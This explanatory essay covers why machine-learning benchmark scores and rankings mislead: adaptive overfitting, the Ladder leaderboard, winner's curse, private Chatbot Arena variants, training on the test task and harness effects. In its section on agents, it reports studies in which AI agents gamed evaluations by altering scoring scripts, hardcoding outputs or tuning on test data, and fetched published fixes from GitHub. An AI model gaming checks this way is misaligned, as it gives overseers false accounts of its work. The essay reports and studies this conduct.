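Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *ImageNot*, concludes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while absolute scores do not, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Researchers relied on this long before anyone had checked it. According to the field's folklore, some of the best ImageNet designs began as experiments on CIFAR-10, whose images were small enough to make each trial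 quick. Researchers would find a promising design there and then scale it up. A design that did better on CIFAR-10 usually did better on ImageNet too, even though its CIFAR-10 accuracy was almost no help in predicting its ImageNet accuracy.

Hardt limits the claim mainly to the ImageNet era. Today's language models differ in how they were prepared for a test, which can reverse their order, and benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking are less stable than the old single-task ones. Koyejo is more cautious even about the classic evidence, calling the 2019 experiment "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The order stayed the same on a new test that was drawn in the same way and happened to be harder, but it may not survive other changes.

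One danger is that a scoring rule applied to every model can affect them unequally. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) concerns models that predict how disturbing one gene will alter the activity of others. Scoring them requires deciding how many of the affected genes to count. Under measures of numerical accuracy, that decision made comparatively little difference except at the smallest numbers. Under a measure called precision, the models' ranking kept changing with the number. The study attributes this to inflated significance. Some models' predictions made effects look more certain than they were, and precision-based scoring was sensitive to this, so the shared rule distorted only their results.

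Sometimes no single ranking is correct. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of getting a neural network to estimate its own uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with random parts switched off, while deep ensembles trains several networks and measures how much they disagree. On the Energy dataset, the estimated probability that dropout was the better method was 1.000 with 50 training examples and 0.019 with 200. This reversal doesn't require any distortion, because which method is better depends on the amount of data. In the notation used earlier, q changes with the conditions, and cancelling d doesn't remove that change. On another dataset, the comparison was still undecided at 200 examples. A claim that one method beats another should therefore state the range of conditions over which it has been tested.

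Rankings also become unreliable when scores are close together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that the leading models on MATH-500 score within one percentage point of each other, while the standard error on the difference between two models is about 3.4 points. A leaderboard will still rank them from first to last. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the leaders were 11.4 points apart, and the test could still distinguish them.

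Label errors are harmless at first but become harmful as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored existing models against corrected ImageNet labels. Among the weaker half of the models, the original and corrected scores rose together along a clear line, as expected if the wrong labels lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The link was weaker among the stronger models, several of which already agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Past that point, a model can raise its score on the original test by reproducing the labellers' mistakes, while a model that gives the correct answers instead loses points.

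## What repeated use of a test does to its scores

ImageNet's ranking of models held up even though researchers tuned their designs on the same photographs for almost ten years. Statistical theory gave little reason to expect this, because a test score is a trustworthy estimate only if the system's developers had no information about the test items. A developer who has scored a hundred versions of a system on the same items has some information about them, even without having looked at any.

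### Where the information gets in

Suppose a researcher is improving a medical question-answering system. Her test set of 1,000 questions is on a server, and she never reads it. She changes one thing, such as the size of the training steps, then retrains the system and submits it to the server, which returns a score. She keeps the change if the score has risen. Otherwise, she undoes it and tries another.

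Suppose one of her changes does nothing useful. The retrained system will still answer some questions differently. Perhaps it gets 12 right that the old version missed and misses 9 that the old version got right. The score goes up by 0.3 points, so she keeps the change. If the score had happened to fall instead, she would have undone it. Her decision depended on which 1,000 questions happened to be in the set, and it carries over to every later version. After several hundred rounds, the system contains both real improvements and changes that merely suit these questions. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. Unlike contamination, it happens without any test question entering the training data, because choosing changes by their scores is enough to fit the system to the test.

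### What statistics can guarantee

For a single system that the developer chose without reference to the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score. The probability that the score on n items differs from the true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k such systems, add up the k probabilities, set the total equal to a small number δ and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

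With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within ε of their true values. With 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 1.4 points for one system, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The bound grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of systems.

The formula also underestimates how many models a test set can evaluate accurately. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and an allowed error of one percentage point, it gives a limit of about 550 models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) replaces the inequality with an exact calculation for models of typical accuracy, which raises the limit to 257,397.

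All this assumes that the developer fixed the k systems before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that violates this assumption. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a contestant submits a thousand lists of random answers. About half of them score above 50% by luck. He keeps those and combines them into a new list by taking their majority answer to each question. Each list he kept is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines these advantages. On a test of 4,000 questions, the new list should score about 61%, though it would get 50% on new questions. That is an error of about 11 points, while the formula allows only 3.6 points for 1,001 systems chosen in advance.

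The guarantee fails because the last list depends on the thousand scores before it. With a different 4,000 questions, the contestant would have kept different lists and submitted something else, so the formula would have to count every system he might have submitted. A test of n items can return n + 1 different scores, so by round k there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible systems, as Mania and colleagues point out. With that count, the formula gives an error of 68 points for 10,000 items and 1,000 rounds, which rules out almost nothing. In the worst case, error grows roughly with √(k/n), so the error after a thousand rounds is about thirty times the error after one.

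### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy limits the feedback from the leaderboard. The organiser sets a margin, say one point. When a submission beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, the server publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If a team at 70% submits a system that scores 70.6%, it sees 70% again. If the system scores 71.4%, the team's published score rises to 71%.

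This defeats the attack because the contestant can no longer tell which random lists were slightly above average. He learns only which ones set a new record, and among a thousand random lists only about seven would do that even without a margin. A team's best score can rise only so many times in steps of at least one point, so few histories are possible and the formula has to cover a manageable number of systems. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so even an enormous number of submissions does limited harm. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). This limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a more accurate leaderboard might be possible.

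The Ladder's drawback is that it is accurate only about the best system so far. A team whose new version falls short doesn't learn by how much, though it would want to know this when using the test to guide improvement.

Choosing the margin is awkward in practice, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two systems. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred there, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when nobody is attacking. A team with many accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a guarantee that requires test data in proportion to the number of accounts.

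### The luck of the best variant

A score can be too high even if nobody adapts to earlier results. Suppose a developer trains 25 variants of a system, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 items. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. The highest of 25 independent draws from a normal curve is on average 1.965 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will score on average about 2.8 points too high, at 72.8%.

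The effect is smaller when the variants err on the same items, as versions of one system usually do. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two variants that each score 70% and err independently would be both right or both wrong on 58% of the items. If that share is about 90% instead, ρ is about 0.75 and the expected excess falls to 1.4 points.

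All 25 variants are equally good, so a developer loses nothing by picking the top scorer. But she does harm when she publishes 72.8% as the system's level, or claims to have beaten a rival that scored 72% in its only attempt.

This is a form of the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied it in language models whose prompts were tuned on benchmark questions. They argue that the useful number is the expected performance, on fresh questions, of the whole procedure of searching for a prompt with a given budget and deploying the result. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it does not measure this.

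Their correction, called SIREN, starts after the search ends. It freezes the shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half. One half determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other half supplies the scores. SIREN repeats this over ten splits and averages the results.

The team tried it on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with eleven models, two search methods and four budgets. The best prompt's score exceeded the team's reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. Relying on that score also gave the wrong answer in 67 of 176 comparisons about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, against 9 for SIREN. Yi-1.5, for example, had a default score of 19.6% in mathematics and a reference value of 19.3% after tuning, but its best prompt scored 21.4%. A developer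 who relied on the best prompt's score would have adopted a tuning procedure that slightly lowered the model's performance.

These averages probably overstate the role of luck. The reference value uses SIREN's own way of weighting prompts, which gives a prompt that scores ten points higher only about a tenth more weight. So part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one on the shortlist, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes this difference with luck. Their study also includes a simpler method, which picks one winner on part of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages over repeated splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below those of best-prompt reporting in every combination of subject and search method. This gap is probably closer to the size of the curse.

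### Why contests show so little overfitting

By this reasoning, a popular benchmark should "rot", as Koyejo puts it. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for signs of this in 120 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores stay secret until the contest ends and then decide the winner. Entrants can adapt only to the public part, so the gap between the two scores estimates the overfitting. The division is usually random, which avoids a problem with Recht and colleagues' new photographs, where a change in difficulty could have hidden some overfitting.

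Of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the busiest received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still agreed closely. Adaptation should be strongest among the top tenth of submissions, but in the four busiest of these contests, the public and private scores of that group differed by at most about one point. In one of the two contests with a visible gap, the private scores were higher. Five of the 34 had larger average gaps, but their test sets were tiny or badly divided. One had 90 public items, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, which made it effectively much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a test set should have at least 10,000 items. In their most sensitive analysis, they found that public and private scores often differed by more than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, so mild overfitting probably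 occurred in some contests.

I would not conclude from this that any test can be reused freely. Kaggle entrants know that the private score will decide the prize, which gives them a reason not to chase the public one, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit. A company that wants a high score on a public benchmark faces neither restraint.

One possible explanation for why the damage was so far below the worst case is that people behave like the Ladder without meaning to. An analyst who checks only whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best, and ignores everything else in the scores, is in effect running Blum and Hardt's algorithm. The worst case requires somebody to cleverly combine hundreds of old results, and few researchers work like that.

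Mania and colleagues offer similarity between models as another explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, on average. Independent errors would have produced 62%. All 66 models classified 27.8% of the images correctly, and all of them failed on 4.7%. Models this similar tend to score too high or too low together, so testing one more adds little chance of a misleading score. Taking similarity into account let about four times as many models share the test set with the same guarantee against misleading scores. If images were either easy for every model or produced independent errors, the number would rise to about 100 million. Real models don't quite fit that assumption, but they share even more mistakes than it predicts, which should help.

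Why the models are so similar is still unknown. Similarity does not prevent progress, since two models that match on 85% of images can still differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. Other proposed explanations for the limited overfitting are that a test with many classes is harder to overfit than one with two, and that analysts make little use of old results. Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations are true.

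### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard without a fixed set of questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. New prompts arrive all the time, so it is hard to overfit to particular items. The winner's curse can still apply, because each score is estimated from a limited number of votes.

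*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests between models. It found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no such variants from academic laboratories.

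To measure the advantage, the team entered two identical copies of a model under different names. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but the paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from twenty in the main text.

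Private testing also gives developers data. When the team went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. In a training experiment, adding Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Koyejo is also a co-author.

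LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine. It estimated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected this gain to disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so training gains there need not carry over to human voters.

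The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary chance, as LMArena argues, because the margin of error on each score was about 21 points either way. But a company that can publish the higher of two such scores benefits from that chance. LMArena's estimate of the benefit looks about right. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. Luck alone could not produce a 100-point gain with that many votes.

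The larger simulated gains depend on how much the variants really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator, criticizes the simulation for mixing those real differences with noise and says the result depends entirely on the spread of scores the team chose. The note argues that picking a truly better variant is not a distortion, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

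That is a reasonable defence of the Arena as a tool for developers, but a weaker one of the Arena as a public ranking. A company that chose from 27 variants has an advantage over a laboratory that entered one, and readers who see only the published scores can't tell how much of a lead comes from better methods and how much from more attempts. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about the operator's first reply, in which the operator stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. If companies can enter dozens of models and publish only the best, Willison objected, the Arena encourages them to game it and hides how well their other attempts did.

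Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every private score permanently and limiting how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three. LMArena made a narrower promise that if a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score will count as "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes reduce the part of the score due to luck, but if 3,000 earlier votes still count, they would remove only about two-fifths of it. Developers could still make unequal numbers of attempts.

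### Agents that run the loop themselves

AI agents can now carry out the whole cycle of editing code, training a model, reading the score and deciding what to keep. They don't need an elaborate strategy to do it well. On the 18 machine-learning research tasks of *FML-bench* (2026), an agent that used simple hill-climbing nearly matched the best agent that explored many branches at once. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes runs lasting several days in which agents tried to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. One agent, using the model Kimi K3, wrote its own program for running trials and used it to run about ninety screening experiments. A record in that contest must average eight training runs with different random seeds, so one lucky run is less likely to win.

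An agent with access to the test can also cheat or come close to it. In a pilot study reported in *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the papers, code and data from five scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the reported results. The agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported scores from a favourable part of the test set, some used test data to choose settings, and others altered the scoring script or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. The researchers avoid calling this malicious because the original code often lacked a clear scoring rule or a fixed division of the data.

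They then rebuilt the setup so that agents saw only training and validation data, while a separate agent ran the final test and another checked for misconduct. The main study covered 20 benchmarks, with eight powerful processors and 12 hours for each run. The misconduct checks flagged no runs, and on every benchmark at least one of four agents beat the best published result. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest on average, improved results by 10.4%. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly all the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates or swapping in a better existing network. The agents had never scored themselves on the final test data, so the loop's own overfitting does not explain these gains. However, taking the best of four agents brings back a little of the winner's curse, which matters for the smallest gain, 1.1% on a protein benchmark. The published models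 may also have had much less tuning.

Benchmarks may also be robust because successful designs have short descriptions, an explanation that Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested with agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. A description of only a few words can't contain much information about the chance features of one test set. The formula given earlier still holds, with k replaced by the number of possible descriptions.

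In experiments on eight datasets, one agent searched for a good model using validation scores. A second agent then had to rebuild the result from only the training data and a summary of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). It largely succeeded with 32 tokens. For one small language model with about 30 unusual design choices, 16 tokens were enough, though performance collapsed at 8. The experiment is more persuasive than the formal guarantee for such summaries, which is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens.

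Bertran and colleagues also gave agents a stricter version of the Ladder, which returns only "improved" or "not improved". The agents did at least as well with this single bit as with full scores. This suggests that the Ladder's limited feedback hinders developers less than it appears to, at least for agents.

The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. These false gains disappeared when a second agent tried to rebuild the systems from short summaries. Overfitting therefore depends heavily on how an agent can use the test, as well as how often.

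None of this evidence establishes what happens after many thousands of trials. In Bertran and colleagues' setup, with 50 trials and seven improvements on 5,000 items, the error is guaranteed to be at most 4.7 points, even with one-bit answers. For 10,000 trials and 20 improvements on 10,000 items, the same formula gives a bound of about 8 points. Actual errors may be far smaller, as they were on Kaggle, but the guarantee would be too weak to determine which of two leading systems is better in most cases.

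To judge a result from such a search, readers need to know how many trials came before it. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes an agent that works within a fixed budget of experiments and logs each one, including those it discards. The final check used economic data from 2017 to 2025, which the researcher assembled only after the search ended, because an agent with internet access could have downloaded the figures itself.

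## When models come to the test differently prepared

A model can score higher on a benchmark because it was trained on similar questions, even if its training data contained none of the benchmark's questions. Two models with the same score may therefore have had very different amounts of this training, and outsiders seldom know how much.

Some developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Others rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers, or choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, called these practices "training on the test task" and distinguished them from contamination.

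Few people would call this cheating. Users want models that answer questions, and no clear line separates mathematics a developer adds to the training data because it is useful from mathematics added because a mathematics benchmark is popular. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

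Contamination is easier to define, but outsiders usually cannot measure it either. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Outsiders could judge how much test data the model had trained on in only nine cases, four because the developer had released its training data and five because it had published an analysis or described how it filtered the data. The paper illustrates the problem with GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation, such as a model recognising the order of a test's questions, but a developer can train a model not to reveal them. Zhang and colleagues therefore want developers to publish overlap figures whenever they report a score on a public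 test. Readers would still not know how much a model had practised on similar questions, even if its overlap were zero.

### Giving 56 models the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Base models have been through pretraining but not the further training that makes a chat assistant. These ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The team split them into models from before and after November 2023, about when developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task.

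Newer models might score higher just because their developers used more computing power, so the team fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. c_e marks the amount of compute at which models begin to beat guessing. θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

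The team then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards, newer and older models differed by about half a point on each benchmark, too small a gap to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more from fine-tuning, and some had scored no better than guessing before it. Accuracy still rose steadily with the computing used to train them, so fine-tuning had not simply made all the models alike.

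As a check, the team used only older models and gave some copies the extra training. This produced gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points, close to the natural ones. Fine-tuning both groups removed the gaps produced in this check.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. Testers normally don't show a model the answer options in ARC Challenge (school-level questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (common sense). They check which option the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the team listed the options under letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the team scored MMLU without listing the options, the lead fell to 0.8 points. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so this points to practice at multiple choice rather than contamination.

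On GSM8K, though, fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples probably teaches some mathematics as well as a format. Equal scores afterwards indicate that the older models could learn skills the newer ones already had, which does not make the newer models' skills any less real.

Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models had scored no better than guessing, but all three families followed similar curves after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one by 16. After this adjustment, progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy available for a given amount of computing, was about a sixth as large as it had first appeared.

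The method worked less well on some harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, the newer models' advantage fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, whereas most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant. How well the adjustment works evidently depends on how closely the practice resembles the test.

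### What happened to "emergent" abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if models seem to lack it until they reach a certain scale and then improve sharply. On MMLU, the older models scored about as well as guessing until pretraining used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat guessing at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/23 as much computing. On GSM8K, 320,000 examples lowered the threshold by a factor of about 17.

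The practice also brought the sharp bend closer to a straight line. A linear relation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the practice and 95% afterwards. Other researchers had attributed emergence to measuring accuracy, which gives no partial credit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gives each option, but the sharp improvement on MMLU remained.

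A threshold of this kind therefore partly reflects the scale at which models learn a task from general training, without specific practice. This is useful to anyone who plans to use a model without adapting it, but it is weak evidence that a smaller model could not learn the task.

### Train-before-test

Testers can apply the same procedure to any benchmark that comes with suitable training data. They fine-tune a copy of each model on that data, use separate validation questions to choose the best version of each copy, and score that version on the test set.

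In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used three learning rates (the size of the training steps) and five passes through the data.

Without the extra training, benchmarks often ranked the models differently. Kendall's τ between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means they agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs of models. With the training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even between the two mathematics tests, τ was only 0.55 without the training and rose to 0.84 with it.

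The team also used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying factors that could account for a table of scores. One factor accounted for 70% of the variation before the training and 86% after it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this factor as a model's potential. To check that fine-tuning had not created it, they ranked base models by how well they predicted fresh text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

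Rankings that agree more are not necessarily more informative. The main factor rises with pretraining compute, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. If every benchmark mostly places large models above small ones, the rankings will agree, but a buyer choosing between two models of similar size may learn little from them. The team also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the result applies to benchmarks on which fine-tuning works.

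Many benchmarks have no training data, and some companies do not let customers easily fine-tune their models. This makes the procedure hardest to apply to many of the models people most want to compare.

### When the practice material changes the score

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Larger datasets might narrow the range, since the procedure assumes enough practice that more would make little difference. But testers would still have to choose a dataset, and one that suited some models better than others could change the ranking.

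Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test requires.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and the model earns a reward for agreeing with it.

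The second stage needs no answer key, but it can go wrong without the first. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority.

This procedure deliberately trains on the test questions, which would ordinarily count as contamination. To see whether this inflated scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and the two scores were very close. Changing the single starting question moved the result by less than one point. On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long. The procedure isn't well suited to writing code, because agreement among a model's attempts doesn't reliably show that a program works.

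Researchers had fine-tuned variants of one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to reason better, and published scores put these variants about 27 points above the base model on average. After Wang and Heckel aligned all of the models, the gap nearly disappeared. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

Some of the original 27 points may be due to differences in how teams ran their tests, since the scores came from different papers. One fine-tuned Llama model had a published score of 50.0% on MATH-500 but scored only 46.3% after Wang and Heckel gave it extra practice. The practice may have harmed the model, or the prompts or length limits may have differed.

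### How much the harness matters

The harness also prepares a model for a test, though it leaves the model unchanged. In a coding agent, it controls which parts of a long conversation remain available to the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed how one harness shortened old tool results and how it responded when work stalled. With a tight limit on how much text the model could process at once, the model solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, up from 43 before the changes.

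Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a harness from the model's developer, Anthropic. In the standard harness, the scores of the six leading models spanned only 4.9 points. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where changing the harness moved scores by up to 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4.

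A more careful experiment found that changing the harness had much smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once. In the study with the 27.4-point range, one harness had scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on problems from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model altered 26%.

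No harness was best overall, but some suited particular models. These are the numbers of successes that two of the models had in 90 attempts, from two runs on the 45 hardest tasks:

| Harness | HY4-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 50 | 41 |
| Claude Code | 47 | 47 |
| OpenCode | 45 | 54 |

A tester using mini-SWE-agent would prefer HY4-Preview, while one using OpenCode would prefer DeepSeek. With only 45 tasks, chance could explain some of this reversal. The effect of the harness is better measured for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on 445 tasks. One likely reason is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. This cut short 34 attempts, 33 of which failed.

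The two sets of findings are compatible, because mature harnesses with similar limits may differ little on average, while a poor connection or a tight memory limit can lower a model's score by dozens of points. A single setting can also undermine the whole test. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of attempts the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access.

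### Four coding scores from one week

In early September 2026, four companies released models within days of each other and published scores on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Anyone ranking the models by these scores would have concluded that Meta's was the best of the four at coding and Anthropic's the worst.

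Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced where the numbers came from. The companies had not run a joint experiment, and they disclosed only part of their set-ups. Google and Meta took rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table repeated whole groups of figures from Anthropic's announcement. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score when the conditions match. But a company may test its new model with a newly tuned harness and the highest effort setting, then compare the result with older or lower-effort scores for its rivals.

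The top three scores were also very close. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so 1.7 points amount to about two tasks.

Other results from the same week differed far more. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5 came first in both tables, although Meta's scores were roughly double Anthropic's. But someone who compared Anthropic's AutomationBench score for Opus 5 with Meta's for GPT-5.6 Sol would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead by almost 20 points.

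Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose two ways to make such scores comparable. A locked-harness test runs every model in the same specified harness. A factorial test runs every model in every harness, so that researchers can separate the model's effect from the harness's and detect combinations that work unusually well or badly. Both require testers to disclose the harness. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards record the versions of the harness and dataset and an exact identifier for the software environment. Liu and Han would add a repeat run, so that readers can compare any difference between harnesses with the ordinary variation between runs.

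### Scores at the same price

Two systems may solve the same number of tasks but use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. The difference in cost would probably be smaller, because OpenCode's total includes stored text, which providers usually charge less to reprocess. When Liu and Han calculated costs at list prices, the largest difference between harnesses was three- to fourfold.

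Using more tokens does not reliably improve a score. Vats and Golev cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness after reading 256.9 million tokens, and 57.8% in another after reading 3.9 million.

Developers also let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) shares a copy of the DeepSWE leaderboard from June 2026. Claude Fable 5 at its maximum setting scored 70% at an average cost of $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 at a very high setting scored 67% at $7.23. The margins of error are 4 and 6 points, so it is uncertain which model scores higher, but Fable 5 cost about $31 per success and GPT-5.5 about $11.

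A cost-matched comparison gives each system the same budget per task. For the price of one attempt by Fable 5, a tester could buy almost three by GPT-5.5. The extra attempts would help only if the tester could recognise a correct one, for example with software tests that the agent can run. This comparison is useful to a buyer, but its result may change when a company changes its prices. It can also fail to show which model can solve the hardest tasks when the budget is unlimited.

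### The model as users receive it

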